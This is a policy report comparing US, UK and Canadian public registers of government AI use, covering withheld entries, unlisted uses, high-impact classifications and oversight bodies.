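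Britain's policy defines what to keep from the public, but it doesn't require departments to write a full confidential record or send one to an overseer. Someone who suspects a department of withholding too much can make a freedom-of-information request and then complain to the Information Commissioner, who can inspect the withheld material. This works better when a published record has a blank field than when the whole record is missing, because the person needs a reason to think there is something to ask about.

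### Canada

Canada's federal register does not override the Access to Information Act, which allows officials to withhold information that could harm defence, international affairs or police investigations.

Two Canadian review bodies can examine uses that are kept secret from the public. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency may review anything the country's two main intelligence agencies do, and the national security work of any other department. It can see almost any document except cabinet secrets. The National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians consists of security-cleared members of both houses. It reports to the prime minister, who can have sensitive passages removed before Parliament receives the report. Both bodies choose what to review, so they may miss an AI use that neither has thought to ask about.

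Overseers also depend on accurate answers. In 2020 the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the national force, told Canada's privacy commissioner that it was not using Clearview AI, a face-search tool built on billions of photographs copied from the internet. It was using the tool, and admitted this publicly soon afterwards. The force said it had used the tool mainly to help child victims of sexual exploitation. In 2021 the commissioner's investigators reported that they had linked about 6% of the searches to identifying victims and that the force could not account for about 85%.

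### Leaving out a use or only a detail

Because the Defense Department is exempt as a whole, outsiders cannot tell how much it has left out or on what grounds. Under OMB's 2025 rules, a civilian agency that cannot publish a detail must remove only that detail and publish the rest. It may leave out a whole use only if sharing it would conflict with law or government-wide policy, such as the exemptions in freedom-of-information law. It may not omit a use just because the public never encounters the system. Nor may it withhold a use to hide waste, lawbreaking or mistakes, or to avoid embarrassment. The executive order on classified information forbids officials to classify information for much the same purposes.

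For its 2024 list of 241 AI uses, the Department of Justice applied the freedom-of-information standard to details that were sensitive for law enforcement and "erred toward partial release rather than full withholding", according to its *AI Inventory* web page. MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* reports that the department described its 2025 list as incomplete because legal and policy restrictions prevented it from sharing some information.

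AI Analytics counts 24 withheld entries among the 3,611 in the 2025 government-wide file, or about one in 150. NASA has 15, the Environmental Protection Agency three, and other agencies six. AI Analytics shows none for the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, or the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the Border Patrol, so the counts probably don't reflect how many sensitive uses each agency has.

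The count covers only entries that an agency left in the file but declined to describe. It does not include details missing from otherwise public entries, such as the supplier names that Immigration and Customs Enforcement replaced with "Law Enforcement Sensitive". It also cannot include uses that never reached the file, or anything in a national security system. The 24 entries are therefore the most visible kind of withholding, but probably not the most common.

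The file also has 285 law enforcement entries. The FBI listed 50 uses in 2025, up from 19 the year before, and classed 27 of them as law enforcement, according to Biometric Update's *FBI's AI biometrics boom is accelerating but paperwork isn't keeping up*. The department had legal grounds to withhold sensitive uses but still published these. That is fairly good evidence that agencies think they can usually describe a police use in a sentence or two without serious risk.

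The entries may not tell readers much. Biometric Update notes the complaint that vague labels and merged entries make it hard to tell sensitive tools apart. Officials who want to protect a use can describe it so broadly that readers learn nothing, without recording that they withheld anything.

The British government recommends a label for withheld information. Where a whole field is exempt, or where a department wants to explain why its answer is thin, officials can write "EXEMPT: National security" or a longer explanation. One sample answer explains that naming a tool's datasets could help malicious people evade it and so endanger British defences. A reader can challenge a reason like that. But in most cases the government advises officials to replace the sensitive detail with a broader description, and it does not require the label. Requiring it whenever officials deliberately make an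 answer vague would add only a few words and would let outsiders distinguish secrecy from careless drafting.

Excluding a whole organisation has the advantage of consistency over withholding details. If an intelligence agency published most of its uses and refused to discuss three, the refusals would themselves reveal something. This is why agencies that "neither confirm nor deny" have to do so even when they have nothing to hide. The argument is strong for an intelligence service but much weaker for the Defense Department, which has more than a million AI users, many of them in ordinary office jobs. OMB could exempt the department's national security systems, as it does at every other agency, and require it to report the rest.

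### Who checks the secrecy

Officials usually have more to fear from releasing too much than from releasing too little, so they will withhold some information that does not need protection. In 2022 Avril Haines, then the US director of national intelligence, wrote to two senators that flaws in the classification system undermined both national security and democratic aims by making it harder to share information.

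The main check on American classification is inside the government. The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, sets standards for classifying information and monitors whether agencies follow them (ISOO, 2026). Its director can require an agency to declassify information, though the agency can appeal to the president. But "law enforcement sensitive" is not a level of classification, so the classification rules don't cover a supplier's name withheld on that ground. Anyone who wants the name has to make a freedom-of-information request and perhaps sue, and judges often defer to agencies on security.

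Cleared overseers also have limited time and staff. Members of the House of Representatives can usually read the classified parts of intelligence bills in a secure room before voting. In 2006 the Boston Globe reported that nearly all had chosen not to that year. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews American counterterrorism programmes, lost its quorum in January 2025 when President Trump removed three of its members. Two months later the Department of Homeland Security made deep cuts to its civil rights office, a type of office that the 2024 framework had relied on to supervise AI. In Britain, the chair of Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee warned in 2025 that it might have to stop work without more money for staff.

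A confidential inventory could make these problems worse. If overseers received thousands of entries with no journalists or charities to point out the odd ones, they might read very few. A shorter list would help, such as the 2024 framework's inventory, which covered only high-impact uses. Overseers would also need technical staff, since a committee that cannot tell a good error rate from a bad one gains little from seeing it.

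Overseers with access to classified records can establish facts that nobody else can. After Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, American officials defended the bulk collection of telephone records as vital against terrorism. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board read the classified case files and reported in January 2014 that it had found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. An entry in a public register could not have shown this. But the board reviewed the programme only after a leak had made it public, so the case also supports giving the public at least an outline of sensitive uses.

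An overseer can read the full record and publish an unclassified summary of what is safe to release, as Canada's review agency does in its annual reports. Readers have to trust the overseer's judgment about what to leave out, which is easier when the overseer is independent of the agency it oversees. The 2024 framework gave the job to the agency's own officials, who reported to its head.

Published totals need less trust and less drafting. The US director of national intelligence already publishes the yearly number of foreign targets under one of the country's main surveillance laws. EU countries must report each year on police use of live face recognition in public places, and the Commission must publish aggregated figures. In 2022 congressional auditors reported that the Defense Department had counted at least 685 AI projects. A total does not reveal the task or the people affected, but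 a legislator who sees it double in a year knows to ask about the increase.

Publishing totals carries some risk, because a small agency reveals something when its count of secret uses goes from zero to one. Combining the figures of several agencies removes most of this risk. Under the 2024 framework, the director of national intelligence could report waivers for all the intelligence agencies together, so an outsider could not have traced a change to any one of them.

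In 2024 OMB required US agencies to submit totals for AI uses that they did not have to list individually, but its 2025 guidance kept only a narrower requirement. If an agency waives safeguards for uses that it withholds from the public, it must publish the number of those uses and the number of requirements waived for each. Civilian agencies could easily publish the other totals again, because they already mark on OMB's form which uses to withhold. The Defense Department would first have to compile a list of its uses.

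## How much the United States federal inventories reveal

Civilian agencies in the United States must file an inventory of the AI they use, so their lists are the best available test of whether a compulsory register captures the uses that matter. Auditors who examined two agencies in 2026 found AI that neither had listed, including tools for building criminal cases and spotting fraudulent loans. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a paper that classifies how organisations use AI, describes the federal inventory as "close to a census" because agencies must report whatever AI they use, but these omissions cast doubt on that description.

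### The legal duty and the 2025 form

The 2020 executive order and the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 require the inventory, but the director of OMB writes the detailed instructions, so a new administration can change the questions without new legislation.

In March 2024, under President Biden, OMB's memorandum M-24-10 set minimum safeguards for AI that agencies classed as "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting". In April 2025, under President Trump, OMB replaced it with memorandum M-25-21, which merged the two labels into one high-impact category and kept many of the safeguards. OMB also shortened the inventory form. The government-wide public file has 62 columns for 2024 and 36 for 2025.

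For 2025, OMB listed 32 fields that could apply to a use an agency reported individually:

| Subject | What the agency reports |
|---|---|
| Identity | Identifier, name, agency, bureau, contact address, whether to withhold the use from the public |
| Status | Stage of development, start date, whether the use is high-impact |
| Purpose | Topic, type of AI, problem to solve, expected benefits, outputs |
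| Supply and security | Whether the agency bought or built the system and from whom, security approval, custom code, link to any open code |
| Data | Data used to train or test the model, link to any open dataset, personal information, privacy assessment, demographic variables |
| Safeguards | Testing, impact assessment, potential impacts, independent review, monitoring, operator training, fail-safe, appeals, consultation |

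Agencies complete the nine fields in the last row only for uses that are both deployed and high-impact. They choose from set answers for eight of the fields and have to write an explanation only for the potential impacts.

An agency can also put a use in a middle category, "presumed high-impact but not high-impact". This category covers AI in an area that OMB presumes to be high-impact, such as biometric identification or federal hiring, when the agency decides that the output is not a principal basis for its decisions. The agency must give a written reason for choosing the middle category, but not for marking a use "not high-impact".

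### How the list grew

In 2022, roughly half or more of federal agencies had not published the inventory that the order required, according to research that Das and colleagues cite. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, then examined the lists of 23 large civilian agencies. Three reported no AI, and the other 20 listed about 1,200 current and planned uses, of which about 200 were in operation. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that five of the 20 had given complete information for every entry. The other 15 had gaps or errors, such as a missing stage of development, and two agencies had listed software that they later decided was not AI. GAO told all 15 to correct their lists. The Department of Homeland Security sent its 2023 inventory in response, and GAO judged that gaps remained.

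The government-wide file had 710 entries for 2023, 2,133 for 2024 and 3,611 for 2025. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* gives an increase of 105% for the last year, counting from an early 2024 total of 1,757. Several agencies missed the 2024 deadline, and their late filings raised that total to 2,133, according to FedScoop, a news site on federal technology. The increase from the full 2024 total is 69%, which is the fairer comparison because it includes the late filers in both years.

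Even 69% probably exaggerates the growth in actual use. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, but its spokeswoman said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that the agency had made no major change in its use of AI. It had started to include research and development projects. Without NASA, entries grew by about 51%. NASA had one of the two longest lists in GAO's count for 2022, then dropped to 18 entries before rising to second place. When FedScoop asked Valerie Wirtschafter, who studies the inventories at the Brookings Institution, whether the rise came from better reporting or new uses, she answered: "It's probably both and also NASA."

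Changes in definition have affected the totals elsewhere too. Officials at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, told GAO that government guidance required them to list every regression model in 2023 but not in 2024. Regression is a basic statistical method that many offices used long before it was called AI. The totals also include uses that agencies had already retired, which made up about 9% of the 2025 entries. A rising total is therefore weak evidence of how much AI the government uses, and it does not show whether agencies have listed their most consequential uses.

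### Uses the lists left out

Finding an unlisted use usually requires access to the agency. GAO had that access at the IRS during an audit that ran from April 2024 to March 2026. In December 2024, the IRS had publicly disclosed 49 uses, while its internal list had 107. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the internal list had grown to 126 by June 2025, and that the IRS had marked 65 of those uses as sensitive or as exempt research, both of which the rules allow agencies to omit.

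They do not explain the other gaps that GAO found. IRS officials described several AI tools that the agency had contracted for to help build criminal cases, but none was on the internal inventory. Anyone at the Treasury or OMB who relied on that inventory would have missed them too. These tools are also much closer to the purpose of a public register than most of what the IRS did list, since its largest group of entries concerned internal efficiency.

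The IRS listed other AI uses late. It had begun 43 of them before it first published an inventory in August 2022, but did not add them even to its internal list until 2023 or later. In November 2022 it started work on a system to identify staff who might misuse IRS data, but did not list it until June 2025. Officials blamed changing definitions and the time it took to explain the rules within the agency. More than a quarter of the entries did not state how the use would benefit the IRS. The agency agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations, including a quality check on every entry.

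The Small Business Administration (SBA), which lends to small companies, published no inventory from 2021 to 2024. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* (2026) reports that the agency's first list, in March 2026, had seven uses, all of which officials said were at an early stage. In September, the SBA's inspector general pointed out an unlisted use, a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic assistance loans.

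An outsider could have come across this project in the government's purchasing records. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the SBA had signed a $300,000 deal with Palantir in January, which federal contracting documents called "SBA Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp". That title describes the supplier's task more clearly than many inventory entries do, but it doesn't show how the SBA would treat a borrower whose loan the model flagged. The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact. SBA managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The agency still accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to set up a process for collecting every AI use.

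Auditors examined only two agencies, and may have chosen them partly because of known problems. Nobody has estimated how many uses are missing from the inventories across the government.

### Tracing one use over several years

An entry can also disappear. The FBI disclosed in 2023 that it was using Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service that analyses images and video, but the Justice Department's 2024 inventory had no such entry. A reader cannot tell whether the FBI had stopped using the service, renamed the entry or decided to leave it out.

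An identifier that stayed with each use would make the history easy to follow. OMB requires agencies to assign one and never to reuse it, but lets them delete that column from the public version. The 2024 government-wide file has no identifiers, and 704 entries in the 2025 file lack one. Das and colleagues therefore had to rebuild the links themselves:

1. They paired entries in the same agency whose titles were identical, using the name of the bureau to separate duplicates, or where one long title began with the other.
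2. They scored the remaining pairs for similarity. The title counted for 72% of the score, the description for 20% and the bureau for 8%.
3. An algorithm proposed the best one-to-one pairing, and one researcher reviewed the likeliest pairs by hand.

The title rules linked 1,162 uses between the 2024 and 2025 files, and the researcher accepted another 170 of the 186 pairs reviewed. A reader can therefore follow 1,332 of the 2,133 uses in the 2024 file into 2025, but only 150 through all three years. Agencies may have renamed, merged or split many of the rest, so Das and colleagues do not assume that an unmatched use had ended or that an unmatched entry in the later file was new.

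The comparison covered only answers that the rules required in both years. Otherwise, a question that no longer applied would have looked newly unanswered.

| Question | Uses compared | Answer appeared in 2025 | Answer disappeared in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the agency obtained the system | 548 | 116 | 5 |
| What data the model relied on | 548 | 140 | 46 |
| Whether the system needed security approval | 548 | 110 | 89 |
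| Whether it used personal information | 485 | 102 | 90 |

Two departments accounted for most of these changes. Justice supplied 100 of the 102 new answers about personal information, after leaving that question blank the year before. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) accounted for 76 of the 90 that disappeared. So how much a reader learned about a system depended more on which department filed the entry than on what the system did.

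The VA disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024 about its Care Assessment Needs Score, which estimates a patient's risk of being admitted to hospital or dying. In 2024 the department said that the score drew on data including medical conditions, laboratory results and social history, and that the model took account of race or ethnicity, sex, age and socioeconomic status. In 2025 it left the questions about data and demographics blank. Nothing in the entry suggests that the score had changed. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that the VA might still be taking the same care and publishing less about it, but that she now had "a lot less confidence" that it was taking that care.

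Agencies sometimes changed their answers from one inventory to the next. From 2019, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used its Hurricane Score to rate, on a scale of one to five, how likely people were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. In 2024 the agency listed false positives and bias as risks. A year later it listed only false positives, removed country of origin from the personal characteristics it listed, and said that the law ruled out an appeal process, though it had earlier reported an established one. ICE did not explain any of these changes, and someone reading only the latest inventory would not know that the earlier answers existed.

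Some information is missing because OMB dropped questions from the 2025 form. In 2024, OMB had asked whether an AI system could act without direct human involvement, and agencies answered no for more than 60% of entries. It had also asked whether people received notice of the AI and could opt out in favour of a human. All of these dropped questions bear directly on how much weight an output carries. OMB did add a question about operator training, and agencies now answer more of the remaining questions. In 2024, about one in five entries had no answer on how the agency obtained its system, compared with under 3% in 2025.

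### Other federal records

Researchers have tried to fill these gaps with records that agencies publish under older laws. In *Triangulating Across US Federal AI Transparency Regimes* (2026), which Das and colleagues describe, Emma Lurie and four co-authors compared the inventory with two other sources. The first is the system-of-records notice, which the Privacy Act requires when an agency keeps files it can search by a person's name or number. The second is the information collection request, which an agency files with OMB before asking ten or more members of the public the same questions.

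Privacy notices could make up for a weakness of the inventory, because they must state what kinds of people the files cover. A reader who matched a notice to an inventory entry might learn both the AI's task and whose records it draws on. But Lurie and her co-authors found the matching difficult because the uses have no lasting identifiers, some entries are much broader than others, and the inventory is updated only once a year.

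The comparison is more promising within one department. DHS listed 158 active uses in its 2024 inventory, up from 67 the year before. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* found that the new entries often added to what the department had already disclosed in its privacy documents, though readers would have had to know about both sources to combine them.

### Who gets the high-impact label

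The high-impact label determines which questions an agency must answer, so it affects disclosure more than any other field. Agencies marked 445 uses as high-impact in 2025, or 12% of the total. In 2024 they marked roughly 16% as rights- or safety-impacting. The VA reported 215 of the 445. The Department of Health and Human Services had the longest list of any agency but marked very few of its uses as high-impact.

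Das and colleagues traced 272 uses from the rights- and safety-impacting categories of 2024. A year later, 44 of them had left the top category. Agencies had moved 16 to the middle category and 28 straight to "not high-impact", and no longer had to report on impact assessments, monitoring or appeals for any of the 44. Agencies gave no reason for 18 of those 28, including all of the VA's.

Some of these downgrades may be correct, since an agency can find that it was too cautious at first. Upgrades were rarer. Of 1,045 traced uses that had been in neither category in 2024, agencies raised 13 to high-impact. The reasons agencies give in writing often don't help outsiders judge the changes. Agencies gave 109 reasons for uses in the middle category, with only 69 different wordings. The Justice Department used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries, beginning "Does not produce an output that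 serves as a principal basis for decisions". One of them was LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial service for looking up records on people. Justice had called it rights-impacting in 2024 and described its outputs identically in both years.

Other agencies gave more specific reasons. FedScoop reported that DHS put ELITE, a Palantir tool that gives immigration officers leads, in the middle category because its outputs "are limited to normalized address data". A reader can at least dispute that reason, for example by pointing out that officers need an address to find and arrest someone.

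The Justice Department classified two entries for the same tool, PATTERN, differently in its 2025 inventory. PATTERN scores how likely a federal prisoner is to reoffend, and under a 2018 law prisoners with high scores generally cannot use the credits they earn in prison programmes to leave early. The department also listed the tool twice in 2024 and called it rights-impacting both times. Both 2025 entries described the output as a recidivism risk score. The Office of Justice Programs, whose research institute has tested the tool's accuracy, classified its entry as high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons, which holds the prisoners, did not.

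Two offices can properly classify the same product differently. But if the research office had only studied the scores while the Bureau of Prisons applied them, a reader would expect the Bureau to have the high-impact entry. Instead, the research office has it, and neither office explained why. A prisoner's lawyer who wanted to know whether anyone had tested the tool, or how to contest a score, would find that the Bureau did not have to answer those questions. The lawyer might not notice the disagreement without finding both entries.

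Critics trace much of the problem to the phrase "principal basis". Wirtschafter called the definition "extremely narrow". Friedler argued that officials would find it easier to decide whether AI played any part in a decision-making process. Her test would cover tools that determine which cases staff look at first. The Social Security Administration, for example, uses a model to identify disability claims that are very likely to succeed, so that staff can decide them quickly. This is close to the invented benefits agency's "straightforward" queue. Agencies classified almost half of such sorting tools as high-impact. With the rest, a person still makes every decision, but the AI has already affected how soon and how carefully that person looks at each case.

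Friedler's test would also catch trivial uses, such as a spell checker that staff run on a decision letter, and agencies would have to document safeguards for each one. The administration has instead narrowed what counts as high-impact. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, told agencies that AI for evaluating job applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the data and the reasoning before adopting the result. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the office's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said too many agencies had assumed that any AI in hiring was high-impact.

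Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington nonprofit, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool that summarises candidates and recommends some of them will probably influence who gets the job. The extent of that influence may depend on whether the official reaches an independent view or, when hurried, copies the recommendation, but the inventory entry would be the same in either case.

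### Blank answers and the April 2026 deadline

Entries labeled high-impact were often incomplete. In the government-wide 2025 file, agencies left the question about potential impacts blank for 102 of about 227 deployed high-impact uses, or 44.9%. Only 18.1% of all these deployed uses had an entry reporting established training for the people who operate the AI. Some agencies that did answer the question about impacts gave little detail. ICE reported that it would identify the impacts of its résumé-screening tool in a later assessment, although the tool was already in use.

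The 44.9% figure needs a qualification, because the VA filed 94 of the 102 blanks and appears to have dealt with all of them since. OMB had given agencies until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum safeguards to their high-impact uses or stop using them. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the VA then completed all nine safeguard fields for 90 deployed uses and moved four others back to development or retired them, which together match its 94 blanks. But the government-wide file that Das and colleagues downloaded in April still had the empty fields, so anyone who relied on it would have missed the information the VA had published on its own website.

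FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the deadline. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified an AI records system as not high-impact, and the Department of Energy did the same for two Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, one of them an ordinary office assistant. These reclassifications may well have been sensible, but they removed the duty to apply the safeguards. Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had posted no update when FedScoop published its report.

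DHS posted an update in July that listed more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages and filled in most of the missing safeguard answers. Some other changes are hard to interpret. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity check for travellers without giving a reason and deleted its published safeguard answers. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) quotes Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology on such downgrades: "the file gets thinner". ICE moved a licence-plate tool back to a pilot, a stage at which the full safeguards need not apply, although it had reported that the tool went into operation in September 2025. DHS also deleted the entry for AskTSA, which helped airport security agency staff sort public enquiries, instead of marking it as retired.

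Other changes gave the public more information. The Transportation Security Administration reclassified a screening tool called Answer Engine as high-impact and described its safeguards. ICE disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been in operation since June 2025. Its previous entry had described the tool as not yet deployed, so the public record had been wrong about a high-impact use for about a year. Bowman considered the new entry a model of good disclosure. ICE also retired the Hurricane Score and the résumé-screening tool, which it had used for only a few months.

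Readers could spot these changes only by comparing the January and July versions. Das and colleagues want OMB to keep earlier answers visible, give each use a lasting public identifier, and require agencies to explain why they move a use into or out of the top category.

OMB could make these changes in its instructions for the 2026 inventory. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published those instructions, though they may already be circulating among officials, as the 2025 instructions were when FedScoop obtained a copy in June 2025. OMB had planned for agencies to publish their 2025 inventories by 2 December, but a government shutdown delayed them until late January.

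### The five questions

The inventory gives only partial information about a product and its purchase. Agencies usually state whether they bought or built a system, and some name the supplier, but OMB no longer asks for the contract number.

The inventories reveal the most about the AI's task, and the description of its output, such as "a score from one to five", tends to be the most useful part. Claims about benefits are often generic and much less informative. Almost 45% mention efficiency, saved time or something similar, while 13 of 2,821 answers mention equity or fairness.

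The form has no field for the people on whom the agency uses the AI. Readers have to infer who they are from the name of the use or the problem it addresses, which is easy for a prison risk score and hard for a document-search tool. The question about demographic variables covers the model's inputs, and only 36 entries in the 2025 file named any demographic variables.

The inventories mostly give the agency's conclusion about whether the AI is a principal basis for decisions. To judge how much weight the output carries, an outsider also needs to know what else the official sees and whether the official has the time and authority to disagree. Entries often identify who can correct an output but rarely explain how that person weighs it against other evidence.

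OMB does not ask agencies which uses they have ruled out, but some volunteer this when they explain why a use is not high-impact. DHS wrote of one tool that its results "cannot be utilized as a determining factor for any enforcement action". A person detained based on a match could cite that limit. But DHS gave the limit as a reason for classifying the tool as not high-impact, and that classification exempted it from reporting whether it trains or monitors the staff who are supposed to respect the limit.

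## How much the British and Canadian registers reveal

British officials write a long record for each tool that affects the public. By April 2026, more than four years after releasing the template, they had published 125 records. Canada's Treasury Board Secretariat instead released short entries on 409 systems in one day in November 2025, using information the government already held.

### Which British tools need a record

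The British template is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). The government released it in November 2021 as a voluntary standard for public bodies and made it compulsory for government departments in February 2024. Under a December 2024 policy, the requirement also covers arm's-length bodies, agencies that work at some distance from ministers, if they provide public services or routinely deal with the public. HM Land Registry must therefore publish records, for example, but the National Infrastructure Commission need not. For councils and the rest of the public sector, the standard is only a recommendation, according to the Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*.

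Departments must record tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about people. The policy defines influence broadly, to include tools that merely assist an official and tools that score or sort cases before anyone looks at them. The benefits agency's "needs checking" queue would therefore need a record in Britain, even though a human decides every claim. Its original letter summaries probably would too, because the policy's examples include a tool that summarises submissions from the public for officials who will base decisions on the summary.

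Whether a department has to publish a record can depend on what it uses the software for. A department that uses text recognition to digitise application forms has to publish one, because the software might misread some applicants' handwriting, but a department that uses it on old archives does not. Similarly, face recognition is in scope when it is used to check passport applicants but not when it is used to unlock civil servants' phones.

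The British requirement usually excludes models that inform general policy, such as forecasts of demand for a service. It also usually excludes individual civil servants' ad hoc use of Microsoft Copilot to summarise meetings. American agencies have to report at least a "yes" on a checklist for such tasks, but British departments need not report them.

The duty to publish begins when a tool reaches the pilot stage. Departments may publish earlier, and the register's search page has a category for tools not yet deployed. When a department retires a tool, it must mark the published record "Retired", whereas an American agency may eventually delete the entry.

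### What a record contains

The two tiers of the UK Government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template*, a short one for the public and a longer one for specialists, cover the following:

| Subject | What the public body writes |
|---|---|
| Summary for the public | Name, short description, website, contact address |
| Responsibility | Organisation, team, the senior official accountable for the tool, the supplier and its role |
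| Purpose | What the tool is and is not for, expected benefits, alternatives considered |
| Place in the decision | How staff use the output, human review, training, appeals |
| Technical details | Models, data used in development, data used in operation |
| Risks | Impact assessments, known risks and what the body does about them |

Officials answer most of these questions in their own words, while American agencies choose from set answers for most of the safeguard questions. The British form has fields for risks and appeals, but Das and Guha's international comparison did not count them. The summary data behind the register's search page leaves out both fields, so anyone working from that data would miss them.

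The government revised the template in May 2025 to suit purchased AI better. The new version separates the data that developers used to build a model from the data that staff put into it. A council that buys a ready-made language model may be unable to describe the developers' data, but it should know which of its own files the model can read.

According to guidance from the Responsible Tech Adoption Unit, most teams take three to five hours to write a record once they have the information. At five hours each, 125 records would have taken 625 hours, or about four months of one person's time, so writing cannot explain why the register grew so slowly. The estimate leaves out the work of finding the tools, getting details from suppliers, and clearing the text with lawyers, press officers and senior managers. The unit also advises teams to consider, before they start, that a record may attract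 media attention. That advice is sensible, but it also reminds officials with controversial tools why they might not want to publish a record.

Suppliers have less room to object than under many contracts. The policy tells buyers to announce in the tender that they will publish a record, and it describes the "use case that a tool is deployed into" as the standard's main focus. Technical answers can be brief, with about as much detail as suppliers often publish in their own white papers.

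### From six records to 125

Public bodies made little use of the standard while it was voluntary. Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports that the register held 59 records in early May 2025 and that 53 of them had been added in the previous 12 months, so six came from the first two and a half years.

After the government made records compulsory, departments published them in batches. PublicTechnology, a news site for British civil servants, reported in February 2025 that almost 30 had been published in two months. The government's progress page gives more than 70 for May 2025. By April 2026 there were 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an OECD blog post about the standard. Das and Guha's comparison, also from 2026, included slightly more than 130 British records. The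 register has roughly doubled in a year, but it still has far fewer entries than NASA alone reported in the American inventory for 2025.

Government policy requires departments to comply with the standard, but no statute does. According to a ministerial answer republished in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments*, the government enforces the standard through processes such as its digital spending controls, under which central officials review a department's plans before it spends the money.

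Since February 2025, a department making certain spending requests has had to explain how it is meeting the commitment to publish records. *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* limits this requirement to requests that officials rate high on a risk and importance scale or place under the "control" level of assurance. A plan to publish later is enough, and a department that answers "no" must explain why, but officials will not automatically reject its request.

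This is a useful point for a check, because the department still wants approval from the centre. But the risk scale depends partly on cost, and PublicTechnology reported that a digital service now counts as high-risk if it will cost more than £50 million over its lifetime. Officials also weigh other risks and political priority, so a cheaper system can still rate high, though a chatbot licence for a few thousand pounds probably won't. A department that puts existing software to a new use makes no spending request, so nobody would question the manager who set up the claims queue. The policy sets no fine for failing to publish, and an official who ignores it mainly risks awkward questions when the department next requests money.

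### What "all identified tools" leaves out

The Government Digital Service says that by the end of 2025 it had published records for "all currently identified in-scope algorithmic tools" in government departments. It says this gives "a full picture of how data and algorithms are used in central government services".

The claim covers only tools that departments had identified by March 2025, so any found or introduced later may be missing. It also excludes arm's-length bodies such as HM Prison and Probation Service, many of which deal with the public far more than their parent departments do. The government's policy says that a tool that scores the risk of harm associated with a detainee, for example, needs a record, but if the prison service ran such a tool without one, the claim could still be true.

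The word "identified" also matters because each department searches for its own tools, with a named official coordinating the work, and decides which ones are in scope. Auditors found that even the American tax agency's internal list was missing some tools for building criminal cases. A British department with similar gaps could publish a record for every tool it had identified and still omit its most sensitive ones.

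Ministers nonetheless cite the register in answer to broader questions. Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026) shows that when an MP asked in February 2026 whether there was a register of AI systems across government, the technology minister Ian Murray pointed to the ATRS. The ATRS does not cover AI that civil servants use only among themselves.

The UK Government's public search page, *Algorithmic transparency records*, gives a rough idea of who takes part. In June 2026 it listed 37 organisations for readers to choose from, including 16 of the 17 departments in the first phase of the compulsory rollout. The exception was the Department for Culture, Media and Sport, which may have no tools in scope. Only nine of Britain's several hundred councils were listed.

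Readers can filter the records by organisation, stage, region and government function, but not by supplier, so they cannot look up every British use of a Palantir or Microsoft product. They also cannot easily tell whether a particular agency has reported. The Met Office and the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency have published records but are missing from the list of organisations, presumably because their records appear under a parent department. The prison service is missing too, and the list alone does not show whether it has reported that way or not at all.

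The gap is widest in policing. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* to a freedom-of-information request explains that police forces are operationally independent of the government and do not have to complete records. At that point they had completed two. One, from Hampshire and Thames Valley Police, covered a tool for assessing risk in domestic abuse cases, and the other, from West Midlands Police, covered an exploratory analysis of sexual convictions. In 2026 the same forces were the only ones on the search page. London's Metropolitan Police, which uses live face recognition on public streets, was not listed. The FBI, by contrast, listed 50 uses of AI in 2025.

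Someone who cannot find a tool in the register can ask about it under freedom-of-information law, but this does not always work. The National Archives refused to name the AI tools it uses, saying that naming them would be likely to prejudice the prevention or detection of crime. It also said that it usually buys AI software as part of larger contracts, so procurement notices would probably not reveal the names either. The government's policy gives the National Archives as an example of a body that must publish records, but its tools may all be internal ones that need no record.

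### A purchased tool against the five questions

Camden Council in London has published a record of RentSense, a product Mobysoft sells to social landlords. The Government Digital Service describes RentSense as a tool that helps the council quickly identify and support people falling behind on their rent.

That sentence answers two of the five questions well. It names the task, and a reader can tell that the people affected are Camden's tenants. It also names the product, which an outsider can use to find the supplier and other landlords that use the same software, but they would need the contract for the price and terms.

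The summary does not indicate how much weight the output carries. An officer might check every rent account and use RentSense to decide whom to call first, or might contact only the tenants it flags. In the second case, a tenant in difficulty whom the software missed might never be offered help. The longer tier has fields on how staff use the output and on human review, which matter more to a tenant than the technical details that follow.

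The summary does not rule out any uses. A list of tenants in arrears would be useful to an officer preparing evictions, even though "support" suggests a sympathetic phone call. Camden could exclude evictions in its answer to the template's question about what a tool is not for, and a tenant's lawyer could hold the council to that answer.

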